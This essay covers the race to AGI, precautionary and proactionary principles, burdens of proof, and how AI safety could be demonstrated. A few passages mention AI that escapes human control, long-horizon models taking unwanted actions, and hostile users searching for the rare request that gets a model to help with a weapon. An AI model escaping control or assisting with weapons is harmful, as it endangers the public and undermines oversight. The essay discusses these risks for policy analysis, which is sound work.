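In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model companies choosing how to divide limited resources between speed and safety. They find that once the market passes a critical size, companies keep racing even though they expect achieving AGI to leave them worse off. In an article from their university, UChicago Harris (2026), Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would affect a company whether or not it took part in the race, so it may as well try to win.

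The heads of AI companies warn about AI while investing billions in it, perhaps because each would prefer a slower race but does not want to slow down alone. A rule that binds everyone could therefore be in their interest. In this model, if one company could credibly promise to slow down, its competitors would slow down too, and all of them could be better off.

When each company has more resources, AGI always arrives sooner, but in a market with few companies the danger can also fall, because each company can do more safety work. Capping computing power in such a market could therefore make the race to AGI more dangerous.

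In this model, dividing the same resources among more companies makes the race more dangerous, because each company puts more of its share into speed. *Competitively Irresponsible* (Polborn 2025), an earlier paper by one of the same economists, finds instead that two competitors are enough to create the danger but that additional ones make everyone less reckless. The evidence for merging AI companies is therefore weak, because the result depends on how economists model the race.

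In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) estimates how much competition could matter. In his example, three racing companies complete the dangerous period in 18 months, with a 75% probability of catastrophe. A common rule that served their joint interests would extend the period to 69 months and lower the probability to about 4%. Because Gan fitted the model to produce the 18-month figure, the result is the contrast with 69 months, not the speed of the race. The calculation leaves out customers and the public, so the companies in the example are going much too fast even for their own good.

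Companies race because each bears only a third of the danger its speed adds, and because going faster improves its chance of winning the prize. Gan finds that the prize accounts for about 65% of the difference in risk, averaged over the two orders in which he can remove these causes.

When one company slows to the pace of the common rule, the others slow only partly, so the industry gets much less of the benefit. More safety research is not enough either. If every company raised the share of its computing power used for safety from 5% to 25%, the probability of catastrophe would still be 54%.

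Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six leading AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed. The audits could reduce the danger, but each company would still gain just as much from going faster.

### The case for racing

A government can impose a common rule on its own companies but not on a rival country. This is the strongest ground for the view that a country should race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum oppose that view, but they first set out the four assumptions behind it:

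- Companies or governments can build AGI soon.
- A country that controls AGI before its rivals could dominate them.
- It matters greatly which country that is, since an authoritarian state might make its rule permanent.
- Another country is already racing or is likely to.

If all four are true, a country that holds back only lets someone else build AGI, perhaps someone who cares less about safety or freedom. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a country a few months behind might never catch up, and that a treaty would be unstable because either side could easily break out of it. Amodei took a related position in an essay that *The Hopium Wars* quotes and disputes. He wanted a coalition of democracies to gain a clear lead in powerful AI, even if only temporarily.

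Supporters of racing can also say that it would bring the large benefits of AGI sooner and that safety researchers need advanced systems to study. And if AI speeds up AI research, even a small lead could grow quickly.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum at first accept the four assumptions and argue that a race would still be more dangerous than its supporters think. Even an AI that does what its makers want could help someone seize power. A country that expects a rival to become dominant might attack first, and AI that can locate submarines or missiles could weaken nuclear deterrence. Technical research alone cannot solve these problems, and laws and treaties take time. Testing also helps little if a country that finds a dangerous system feels unable to stop.

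Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the belief motivating the race to superintelligence is also a reason to fear the race. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, rivals have a strong reason to go to war before anyone gets it.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum then question whether the winner would dominate. A small lead may not be enough, and rivals could steal the winner's models or sabotage its data centres. They show how these objections change the choice using a simple payoff table, in which only the order of the numbers matters.

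| What the two countries do | Payoffs according to supporters of racing | Payoffs after the objections |
|---|---|---|
| Neither races | 3 each | 3 each |
| One races alone | 4 for the racer, 0 for the other | 3 for the racer, 0 for the other |
| Both race | 2 each | 1 each |

In the middle column, racing is always better, as in the example of the two companies. In the last column, racing and holding back are equally good for a country if its rival holds back, but racing is better if the rival races (1 instead of 0). The revised numbers alone therefore do not show that racing is a mistake.

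The case against racing depends on a country's ability to influence its rival. If racing leads the rival to race too, both get 1 instead of 3. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race. They add that human extinction may be much worse than a rival's dominance. If so, the payoff when both race could fall below 0, and holding back would be better even against a rival that is certain to race.

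They also argued in 2025 that no race to AGI was under way, because governments were investing relatively little and researchers moved freely between companies and countries. That claim is harder to defend now that President Trump has refused a slowdown because he wants the US to win. His refusal could help persuade China to race, though it doesn't prove that China is already doing so.

Countries can also try to change the incentives. One proposal is deterrence, in which each country threatens to sabotage any project that gets close to superintelligence. This might delay superintelligence, but chips and algorithms would keep improving, and a country that mistook an ordinary data centre for a secret project might bomb it.

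Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum prefer agreements with inspections and penalties, and point out that rivals cooperated during the Cold War. The inspections would have to catch small violations, and the penalties for them would have to be severe, because a country that believed AGI would make it dominant would have a strong incentive to cheat.

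## What a burden of proof is and the rules that assign it

Inspectors checking compliance with an AI agreement will sometimes find suspicious evidence that doesn't prove a violation. For example, a data centre might use more power than its owners declared, but there might be an innocent explanation. The agreement therefore needs a rule about who gets the benefit of the doubt. Any law that lets a government restrict a technology needs such a rule too, because someone usually has to decide before the evidence is complete.

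The burden of proof determines which side loses when the evidence is inconclusive. It means little without a standard of proof, which is how strong the evidence must be for the side with the burden to succeed. If a manufacturer has to prove that a product is safe, the standard could be that safety is more likely than not, which most products could meet, or that no doubt remains, which almost none could meet.

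### A criminal trial and a new drug

In a criminal trial, the prosecution bears the burden, and the standard is proof beyond reasonable doubt. Jurors who think the defendant is probably guilty but still have reasonable doubts must acquit. A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States bears the burden of showing the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), with well-controlled trials, that the drug works and is safe enough for its intended use. Unlike a criminal defendant, the company loses if the evidence is inconclusive, because the FDA won't approve the drug.

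A burden of proof is different from a prior probability, which is how likely someone thinks a claim is before seeing the evidence. A juror may believe that most people who stand trial are guilty, but she still has to acquit the defendant if the prosecution's case is weak. A drug company would still have to show that its new drug is safe and effective even if nine out of ten new drugs turned out to be.

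The duty to produce evidence is also separate from the burden of proof. In many courts, a defendant who claims self-defence has to offer some evidence of it, such as a witness to the attack. The prosecution then has to disprove the claim beyond reasonable doubt. Likewise, a government could make a chemical company hand over its test results, but the government would still have to show that the chemical is dangerous.

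Both sides of the dispute over technology use the language of the criminal trial. An appendix published by California's environmental agency, CalEPA (2003), contains the complaint that dangerous products count as "innocent until proven guilty" while the public has to prove the harm. Max More, a philosopher who favours faster technological progress, complains that activists treat synthetic chemicals as guilty until proven innocent. The comparison doesn't help either side much. Courts presume innocence because punishing an innocent person is a grave wrong, and that reason doesn't apply to chemicals. But banning a chemical can hurt people who make or need it, and allowing it can poison people, so the burden of proof should depend on how bad those harms are.

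### Three rules for new technologies

The precautionary principle is a family of rules that either reject uncertainty about serious harm as an excuse for inaction or require someone to prove safety first. The best-known version is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). When there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, it bars governments from using "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. It does not require anyone to prove that an activity is safe, and a government can still decline to act because a measure costs too much or the evidence is very weak.

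A stricter version came from a meeting in January 1998 at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin. The 32 participants included scientists, philosophers, lawyers and environmental activists. The Science and Environmental Health Network, which helped to organise the meeting, published their statement in *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998). The participants wanted precautionary measures whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, even if scientists have not fully established cause and effect. They also wanted "the proponent of an activity, rather than the public" to bear the burden of proof. Unlike Principle 15, their statement isn't limited to serious or irreversible harm and doesn't mention cost. It also sets no standard of proof, so it leaves open what a proponent would have to show.

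More's proactionary principle reverses the burden. He developed it after a 2004 summit of the Extropy Institute, part of a movement that some e/acc sympathisers regard as their forerunner. In *The Proactionary Principle* (2005), he argues that the freedom to innovate is highly valuable, so the burden of proof "belongs to those who propose restrictive measures". They should restrict an activity only if its possible impact has "both significant probability and severity", and they should count the opportunities a restriction would destroy. More also wants decision-makers to treat natural and technological risks alike and to revisit each decision.

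More's premise doesn't fully support his conclusion. If the freedom to innovate is valuable, a mistaken restriction does harm, but a mistaken permission could do even more. His priorities also conflict in the most disputed cases. He would put proven and immediate threats ahead of hypothetical and distant ones, but irreversible effects ahead of temporary ones. An AI catastrophe is both hypothetical and irreversible, so a reader could use his principle to argue for either more or less attention to it.

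| Rule | When it applies | Who loses if the evidence is inconclusive | Standard of proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principle 15 | Threats of serious or irreversible damage | Not stated, but uncertainty is no excuse for delay | Less than full certainty |
| Wingspread Statement | Any threat of harm to health or the environment | Those who want to go ahead | Not stated |
| Proactionary principle | Any proposal to restrict a technology | Those who want to restrict it | Significant probability and severity |

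Suppose there is a 20% chance that a pesticide damages farm workers' nerves, and that farmers could use a slightly more expensive substitute. Principle 15 would not allow a government to refuse to act merely because the damage is unproven. The Wingspread rule would require the maker to show that the pesticide is safe, and the maker would probably fail. More's rule would require the pesticide's critics to make the case for a ban, but they might succeed, because a 20% chance of nerve damage could well count as significant. The rules differ most when the evidence of harm is weaker.

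More also thinks common law handles such risks better because it makes people pay for the injuries they cause, in proportion to how foreseeable the risk was. He compares precaution to a court order that stops an activity before anyone has proved harm, except that no court issues it. Liability gives a pesticide maker good reason to be careful if injured workers can sue and the company can pay. It gives much less protection against a harm that would cost many times more than the company could pay or leave nobody to sue.

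### Whether expected value makes burdens unnecessary

A burden of proof seems unnecessary if a decision-maker knows the probabilities and how bad each kind of mistake would be. A false alarm means restricting something harmless, and a missed danger means permitting something harmful. By the break-even formula, a government should restrict a technology when the probability of harm is above F / (F + M), where F is how bad a false alarm would be and M is how bad a missed danger would be. If a missed danger would be 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 5%. The same reasoning applies to a criminal trial. If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, jurors should convict only when they are more than 91% sure of guilt. On this view, what people call a burden of proof is just a threshold far from 50%, and the evidence is never "insufficient", because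 it always yields a probability that is either above or below the threshold.

In *The Precautionary Principle as a Basis for Decision Making* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that weighing costs against benefits can give decisions a principled basis that the precautionary principle cannot.

The formula does explain why one standard of proof cannot suit every decision. Philosophers make a related point with the argument from inductive risk, which holds that the evidence needed to accept a claim depends partly on how bad it would be to accept it wrongly. Some critics reply that a scientist can accept a hypothesis without recommending any action, but a regulator who must approve or refuse a product can't separate the two so easily. The European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?* criticises some scientists for waiting for very strong evidence before they accept that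 something causes harm. Waiting may be sensible for a scientific journal, where the main worry is publishing a false claim, but too slow for a regulator deciding whether people should go on drinking the water.

But people may disagree about which probability to use in the formula. Suppose a technology passes a test that a safe technology is ten times as likely to pass as a dangerous one. By Bayes' rule, someone who began with a 2% probability of danger should now put it at 0.2%. Someone who began at 50% should put it at 9%, and someone who began at 90% should still put it at 47%. With a threshold of 5%, the first person would have allowed the technology before the test, and the other two would still restrict it afterwards. To bring the third person below 5%, a safe technology would have to be more than 171 times as likely to pass the test as a dangerous one.

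A government can't use all three starting points at once, but it can decide in advance which side must produce evidence of a given strength and apply that rule to everyone. This still chooses a prior indirectly, since any fixed standard suits some starting points better than others. However, legislators can debate the standard publicly before they know which company will benefit from it, instead of letting each official act on a private guess.

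The burden of proof also matters when one side holds the evidence. Suppose 20% of a certain class of chemicals are harmful and the break-even probability is 25%. A regulator who knows nothing more about a particular chemical would allow it. A maker with worrying test results would therefore do best to withhold them, and a maker who had run no tests would have little reason to start. If the maker bears the burden, a maker who stays silent cannot sell the product. *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) cites the legal scholar Jonathan Wiener, who warns that shifting the burden can cause too much regulation but supports doing it because the proponent can best produce the information.

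An alert regulator could treat a company's silence as a bad sign without any formal burden of proof, but only if she knew the company had run tests. Placing the burden on the company creates a different problem, because the company can repeat a test and report only the good results. If a useless drug has a 5% chance of passing a trial by luck, a company that runs 20 trials has a 64% chance of getting at least one pass. The burden works better if companies must also register every trial before it starts and publish all the results.

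Finally, one side may be able to afford testing when the other cannot. Suppose a factory's discharge has an expected cost of $300 for each of its 10,000 neighbours, or $3 million in total, and a $1 million study would show how to prevent the harm. The study is worthwhile, but no single neighbour would pay for it, so if the neighbours have to prove harm, the study may never happen. Conversely, if a small invention would bring society $5 million in benefits but the required tests cost $20 million, putting the burden on its maker keeps it off the market even if it is almost certainly safe. Governments can reduce this loss by demanding less evidence where the worst plausible harm is small.

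### Whether strong precaution forbids everything

Sunstein accepts weak versions of the precautionary principle, such as Principle 15. He thinks they state a truism, but a useful one, because it corrects people who demand certainty before acting. In a survey he cites, nearly a fifth of Americans agreed that nobody should take costly steps against global warming until people were sure it was a problem. He also suggests matching the response to the evidence, so that weak evidence leads to more research, stronger evidence to public disclosure, and still stronger evidence to controls.

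He criticizes the strong version, which he takes to require regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. He objects that it gives no direction, not that it makes society too cautious, because regulation creates risks too. Strict rules for new medicines protect some patients from bad drugs but deprive others of good ones. A ban on nuclear power may lead a country to burn more coal. When the US government was considering a stricter limit on arsenic in drinking water, the limit was expected to cost more than $200 million a year and save between 5 and 112 lives. Officials worried that the cost would drive some small water companies out of business and send their customers to private wells with even more arsenic. If the principle forbids every step that might do serious harm, it forbids both adopting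 the stricter limit and keeping the old one.

In Sunstein's account, so many people still find it helpful because they notice only some of the risks. People feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain they never receive, so they overlook the patients a delayed drug would have saved. They also tend to think of nature as safe, and they worry most about dangers that come easily to mind, such as plane crashes, and little about others, such as heat waves.

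This argument works well against a rule triggered by any possible harm, but less well against a burden of proof. If the proponents of anything new have to prove their case and fail, things stay as they are, which is a definite result rather than paralysis. That result can be bad, since the existing situation may be more dangerous than the new technology. A country that already relies on coal would keep burning it while it waited for proof that reactors were safe. And if a ban is itself something new, its proponents would also have to prove their case. So the rule would protect whatever already exists, whether or not it is safe.

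Stephen Gardiner's reply is to limit where strong precaution applies. In *A core precautionary principle* (2006), he bases it on the maximin rule, which recommends the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The philosopher Daniel Steel (2015), in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, summarises Gardiner's conditions for using it:

- Nobody knows anything about the probabilities of the outcomes.
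- The precaution is sure to prevent the catastrophe.
- The precaution costs very little.
- Every alternative might lead to catastrophe.

Few disputes about powerful technologies meet all four conditions. During a pause in AI development, people could die waiting for cures, and the pause might not prevent a catastrophe, since someone could build the same system later or in secret.

Steel agrees that Gardiner avoids Sunstein's paradox, but thinks he does so by keeping only the easy cases. When a precaution is certain to work and sacrifices almost nothing, many other rules support it too, so these cases don't show which rule to follow in harder ones. One of those other rules is minimax regret, under which people choose the option that could leave them least far below the best they might have had. Suppose a ban always gives 0, while permission gives 1 if the technology is harmless and −1,000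 if it is harmful. Maximin favours the ban because its worst outcome is 0. Minimax regret also favours it, because a ban could forgo at most 1 while permission could lose 1,000. Suppose instead that permission gives 100 if the technology is harmless and −10 if it is harmful. Maximin still favours the ban, but minimax regret favours permission, because a ban could forgo 100 while permission could lose only 10.

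*There is no core to precaution* (2009) raises a different objection to Gardiner's paper. It denies that precautionary principles can be ranked as weaker or stronger around a common centre, and offers a set of precautionary practices from navigation as a better match for people's intuitions. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) drops Gardiner's first condition and defends precaution as a way of giving extra weight to worse outcomes even when their probabilities are known. Many people already do this when they buy insurance. In Sunstein's example, most people would accept a sure loss of $20 to avoid a 1% chance of losing $1,980, although the gamble costs only $19.80 on average. Someone who weighs outcomes this way would restrict a dangerous technology at a somewhat lower probability of harm than the expected-value formula recommends, without having to forbid everything.

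Steel's own answer keeps the wider scope and adds two tests. The first, consistency, is that the version of the principle used to justify a precaution must not also rule out that precaution. Under one version, governments must ban any activity that might do serious harm. This version rules out nuclear power, but if banning nuclear power might lead to more coal burning, it also rules out the ban and so can't justify it. Another version might require governments to replace an activity when there is scientific evidence of serious harm and a feasible alternative exists. If solar panels could replace the reactors, and nobody had comparable evidence against solar panels, the replacement would pass the test. The second test, efficiency, is to choose the cheapest of the precautions that pass the first.

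These tests answer the objection that precaution must contradict itself. Someone applying them still has to judge how much evidence of harm should trigger a precaution, because Steel lets that vary from case to case. Sometimes no version of the precautionary principle will consistently justify a proposed precaution. Steel's possible example is the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which its supporters presented as a precaution. A worldwide ban on AI that required oppressive surveillance could fail for a similar reason, while a requirement to test new systems in isolation would be more likely to pass.

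### False alarms and missed dangers

Accelerationists often say that precaution leads to many false alarms. Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner checked this claim in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter published by the European Environment Agency in 2013. They examined 88 cases that others had described as needless regulation and agreed in only four.

They found the cases by searching the literature for terms such as "over-regulation" and "health scares", and interviewing experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. Most cases came from a small number of books and articles, several of them by critics of regulation. They counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence had shown with at least "high confidence", which they define as 67–95%, that the risk was not real.

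About a third of the 88 cases turned out to be real risks. Acid rain, which critics had called a false alarm, had damaged some sensitive forests in the eastern United States. In another third, such as the long-term effects of mobile phones, the evidence was still uncertain. The remaining cases included alarms that never led to regulation, such as the supposed link between the measles-mumps-rubella vaccine and autism.

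These were the four that Hansen and Tickner accepted:

- In 1971, the US Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra corn because it expected a crop disease to return.
- In 1976, the US government tried to vaccinate everyone against swine flu.
- In 1977, it required warning labels on the sweetener saccharin.
- The FDA was reluctant to allow food irradiation, which kills germs and makes food last longer.

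Only the last two restricted a product or technology. The first two were large programmes to prevent a natural disaster, so they are little evidence of whether governments are too strict with inventors.

Four out of 88 is about 5%, but this is not the rate at which precautionary rules go wrong, because Hansen and Tickner started from a list of alleged false alarms rather than a random sample of regulations. They also put the burden of proof on the critics by not counting a case as a false alarm if the evidence was uncertain. That standard is hard to meet. They mention that the International Agency for Research on Cancer had classed only one substance as probably not causing cancer in humans. If half of the uncertain cases later proved harmless, and regulators had acted on them, the number of false alarms would rise from four to about 19, or more than a fifth of the total.

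Their definition also leaves out some of the harm that accelerationists complain about, because a regulation can be far too strict even when the risk is real. Hansen and Tickner do not count the halt in American nuclear construction after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, partly because nuclear waste and reactor accidents are real problems and partly because high costs had already reduced orders. Comparing nuclear power with the coal that was burned instead could lead to a different verdict. Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are rare compared with missed dangers, but they did not count missed dangers in the same way. The agency's first collection of such cases, from 2001, contained only hazards on which governments had acted too late. Tickner had also taken part in the Wingspread meeting, which is a reason to check his classifications, though not to dismiss them.

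Acting on a false alarm can also be a reasonable decision. In January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a flu virus similar to the one that had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918–19, and one of them died. Experts knew of no new strain that had appeared without causing a major epidemic. President Ford's vaccination plan cost $135 million, while the flu pandemic of 1968 had cost the United States $3.9 billion. If vaccination could have prevented a loss of that size, the plan was worth its price if the probability of a pandemic was above about 3.5%. This rough figure leaves out the vaccine's side effects, which included some deaths. One adviser had suggested storing the vaccine until the danger was clearer, but officials feared they could not then distribute it in time. The epidemic never came, and only 40 million of 200 million Americans were vaccinated.

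A government that restricts technologies that each have a 10% chance of serious harm should expect about nine false alarms for every danger it prevents. This may still be the right policy if the harm is bad enough. A long list of false alarms shows that precaution has drawbacks, but not that they outweigh its benefits.

Some precautions reduce a risk while giving up very little of the benefit. In the 1970s, US scientists worried that nitrites, which protect cured meat from the bacteria that cause botulism, could form cancer-causing compounds in the body. Instead of banning nitrites, regulators in 1978 lowered the amount permitted in bacon and required producers to add a form of vitamin C or a similar chemical, which blocks the harmful reaction. Within a year after monitoring began, nearly all bacon was free of measurable amounts of the compounds, and the meat was still protected.

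### What faster drug approval saved

Medicine offers better evidence on the harm of waiting, because researchers can compare drugs that reach patients sooner with drugs that reach them later. *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (2008), by the economist Tomas Philipson and his colleagues, examined a 1992 law that funded faster FDA reviews through fees on drug companies. It estimated that earlier access to drugs saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. Even on extreme assumptions, the drugs submitted under the new system and later withdrawn for safety reasons led to the loss of about 56,000 years of life.

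By these figures, faster approval saved at least two and a half times as many years of life as it took away. Philipson and his colleagues calculated the benefits by estimating the economic gains to patients and companies and then converting the money into years of life, not by counting patients who survived.

The estimate supports the accelerationist claim that delay can kill. It does not show that drug companies should no longer have to prove their case, because the 1992 law left that burden with them. The FDA just had more staff to read the evidence. So some of the harm that people blame on the burden of proof may come from slow review, and a government can reduce that harm without lowering the standard of proof.

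### Harms without a precedent

Neither record can settle how to treat a technology that might end human life. The FDA can withdraw a bad drug, and doctors can count the patients it has hurt. But according to the ruin argument, if people missed a danger that killed everyone, nobody would be left to correct the mistake or include it in a later review.

A false alarm about such a technology could also go unnoticed. Researchers could clear saccharin because people kept using it and scientists kept studying it. If governments permanently banned superintelligence, they might never learn whether it would have been safe. A review that followed Hansen and Tickner's rules would have to classify the case as undecided, however many people had died of diseases that superintelligence could have cured.

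The harm done by past errors is also a poor guide to the harm possible here. The false alarms that Hansen and Tickner accepted as genuine mainly cost money, though the swine flu programme also caused some deaths. Needlessly delaying a technology that would halve mortality could do far more harm than all of those false alarms combined. A missed danger could also do more harm than any drug the FDA has approved.

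## Who must prove what about advanced AI

If past errors are a poor guide to a technology that might end human life, a lot depends on which side has the burden of proof when the evidence is inconclusive. Many AI evaluations put it on whoever suspects danger. Suppose an outside team has two weeks to find out whether a new model could help someone build a biological weapon. If the team finds nothing, the company releases the model, even if two weeks were far too short. Under the opposite rule, the company would have to show that the model is safe, and an inconclusive test would count against release.

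### Why developers might bear the burden

Supporters of the opposite rule argue that developers create the risk, know most about it and profit if all goes well. As Häggström objected, people outside the company never agreed to the danger, so whoever exposes them to it owes them a justification. A company that expects to earn billions from a model can afford to test it, but it also has a reason to present the results favourably. The argument from profit therefore supports making the company pay for the evidence, but not letting it judge that evidence.

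The strongest argument for placing the burden of proof on developers is that they have more information. A developer can examine the training data, the model's internal workings and the experiments that went wrong, while outside evaluators usually have less money, expertise and access. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) draws on a similar point by Judge Weeramantry of the International Court of Justice, who argued in a 1995 case about French nuclear tests that the party causing environmental damage may hold most of the evidence of it.

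Druzin and colleagues conclude that international law already obliges states to reduce the existential risk from AI, because of the precautionary principle and the human right to life. They think this duty holds even though scientists disagree about how large the risk is. But it doesn't determine what companies have to prove, since a state could meet it by funding its own inspectors and leaving the burden of proof with them.

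*Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) proposes a procedure for placing the burden of proof on developers. A regulator lists the dangers and sets the highest acceptable probability for each, and the developer has to show that its work stays below every limit. The paper's examples are 1 in 1,000 for an unexpected economic shock, 1 in 10,000 for misinformation that seriously threatens democratic institutions, and 1 in 100,000 for an AI that escapes human control. The paper compares this with nuclear power, where American reactor designers have to show that they expect core damage less than once in 10,000 years.

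They offer the AI thresholds only as illustrations and do not say what period each one covers. The period makes a big difference because a risk of 1 in 100,000 per day adds up to about 0.4% a year and 31% over a century.

### Whether the demand amounts to a ban

The obvious objection to demanding proof of safety is that nobody knows what it would look like for an advanced AI. If a government took the demand literally, no company could meet it, and all development would stop. If it accepted weaker evidence, companies might file thousands of pages that satisfied officials without making anything safer, and only large companies could afford to do so. Companies might also prove something narrow, such as that a model never uses racial slurs, which has little to do with the risk of catastrophe.

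Supporters can reply that the standard of proof can be a probability rather than certainty, and can rise with a model's capability. Most AI systems would pass easily. A model that only summarises documents might need a few days of tests, while one that can break into computer networks would need much stronger evidence.

This reply works for most systems but not for the most capable ones. Engineers can estimate how often a reactor core will suffer damage because they have decades of data on pump and valve failures, but they have no comparable data on AI systems that try to escape human control. A limit of 1 in 100,000 on that danger would therefore stop the most capable systems until someone found a way to measure it. Its supporters should admit that this is a temporary ban. Whether the ban is a fault depends on how dangerous those systems are.

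One compromise is to split the burden of proof, so that critics first have to show that a kind of technology could be gravely dangerous, and only then do developers have to show that each system of that kind is safe. Under this rule, bicycle makers would not have had to prove that bicycles were safe before selling them, because nobody had a serious case that bicycles could be gravely dangerous. But once physicists had explained how a chain reaction could cause a huge explosion, it would have been unreasonable to wait for an accident before asking reactor builders to show that their reactors were safe.

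The compromise answers the accelerationist complaint that placing the burden of proof on inventors would have stifled most past inventions. It doesn't specify how strong a case critics must make first. Many risk-focused writers think experts' estimates of the danger from AI are already enough.

### Whether unreliable probabilities favour either side

Narayanan and Kapoor, who describe AI as a normal technology, argue that estimates of the probability of extinction by AI are not reliable enough to guide policy. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they say a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in three ways. The first is to count similar past events, as a car insurer does, but no past event is similar enough to extinction by AI. The second is to use a trusted theory, as astronomers do when they estimate the risk from large asteroids from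 the frequency of small ones, but nobody has such a theory of AI. That leaves forecasters with the third, personal judgment.

Estimates of the risk from advanced AI differ widely. In a months-long forecasting tournament in late 2022, the median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median forecasting specialist at 0.38%. The middle half of the AI experts' estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%. Few participants changed their minds, although the organisers paid them to persuade one another.

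Forecasters' records on other questions don't show whose estimates of AI risk to trust. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one never gives an answer below 1%. With a common scoring method, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to tell which was better. A forecaster could therefore exaggerate rare dangers for a whole career without anyone noticing. The same method imposes an infinite penalty on anyone who gives a probability of zero to something that then happens, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to guess high.

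They conclude that governments should not use such numbers to justify restricting AI development. In their view, the state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so those who want restrictions must justify their estimates. They recommend policies that would do good even if the risk were negligible.

Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism of numerical estimates of extinction risk is convincing, but it applies to low estimates as much as to high ones. If AI did cause extinction, nobody would survive to check the forecasts that had called it impossible. They also say that restricting AI would probably increase existential risk, but it is hard to see how they can be confident of this if nobody can estimate that risk.

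Unreliable risk estimates do not by themselves favour permitting AI or restricting it. Without a trustworthy estimate, whether a government permits AI depends on whether it requires one before restricting AI or before permitting it. The choice between these requirements has to rest on something else, such as the harm of wrongly permitting or wrongly restricting AI, or the value of freedom. Narayanan and Kapoor rely on freedom. But permitting AI also depends on the controversial belief that the danger is small, and it exposes people who reject that belief to the danger.

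Rough numbers can still be enough for some decisions. Suppose a restriction would remove the whole risk. If it is worthwhile at any risk above 0.1%, both median forecasts in the tournament are high enough to justify it, and if it is worthwhile only above 20%, neither is. The disagreement affects the decision when the threshold falls between the two medians, at 1% for example. Measures that impose little burden, such as telling regulators about dangerous test results, have low thresholds. Stopping AI development for decades has a much higher one, unless extinction counts as far worse than the deaths of everyone alive.

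### Taking unlikely dangers seriously

In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) argues that the heavier burden of proof falls on those who dismiss a possible disaster. The worse a failure would be, he says, the less likely it must be before people can safely ignore it. Emergency rooms follow this rule when they examine many patients who turn out not to have had heart attacks, so that they miss as few real ones as possible. Price criticises an editorial in *Nature* that dismissed talk of existential risk from AI as fearmongering, because he thinks the editors could do so responsibly only if they were extremely sure they were right.

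His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The night before the launch, engineers warned that cold weather could make the rubber seals in its booster rockets fail. NASA officials were dismissive, and the engineers' own managers overruled them. NASA's management said it aimed for a risk of 1 in 100,000 per launch, while its engineers thought the risk was about 1 in 100.

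For AI, Price suggests commercial aviation as a crude upper limit on risk, with about one serious accident in 10 million flights. The comparison is hard to apply, because airlines make 100,000 flights a day and nobody has said what in AI corresponds to one flight. Still, the limit would have to be far below the usual estimates of AI risk. Even the 0.38% in the forecasting tournament is 38,000 times as high as one in 10 million.

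Price's rule supports investigating a danger more readily than it supports restricting a technology. Examining a patient for a heart attack takes an hour and harms almost no one, but a long delay to AI could let people die of diseases it would have cured. The analogy with *Challenger* is also imperfect, as he partly acknowledges, because the engineers had designed the rockets and knew how cold affected the seals. AI researchers have never seen a superintelligence, so their warnings depend more on argument and less on measurement. That is a reason to give their warnings less weight than the engineers' warnings deserved, but not to ignore them.

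### What a clean test record can show

Developers could try to measure the danger by testing a model many times. As with the record of past inventions, a clean record counts against any failure rate that would have made it very unlikely. A model that fails in a fraction p of all trials passes n in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

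After n trials without a failure, statisticians can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. They call this the rule of three. This table shows how many failure-free trials are required for different limits on the failure rate.

| Clean trials | Highest failure rate they leave plausible |
|---|---|
| 300 | 1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million |

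A failure rate of 0.01% may still be too high, because a model given a million tasks a day would fail 100 times a day. The rule also explains why the shuttle's record could not settle the dispute at NASA. After 24 flights without the loss of a crew, a failure rate of up to about 12% was still plausible. Even if the engineers' estimate of 1% was right, the chance of 24 safe flights was 79%.

The rule applies only if the trials are independent, so that each one gives new information, and representative of real use. AI tests may meet neither condition.

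Suppose a company runs 30,000 trials by repeating each of 300 tasks 100 times. If the model does much the same thing each time it repeats a task, the company has learned little more than it would from 300 trials, which support a limit of 1% instead of 0.01%. Testing variations on a few themes has a similar problem, since a model that handles one variation well will probably handle the rest well too.

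Tests can also be too short to represent real use. If 30,000 one-hour trials produce no failures, the risk of failure is probably below 0.01% per hour. But over a 100-hour task, that could add up to 1%, and more if the risk grows as the model works. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model built for long tasks had more opportunities to take unwanted actions. It recommends that tests match the length and variety of real use.

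Another difference is that some users are hostile. Even if only one request in a million gets a model to help with a weapon, someone who wants that help will search for that one, so the average failure rate is of little use.

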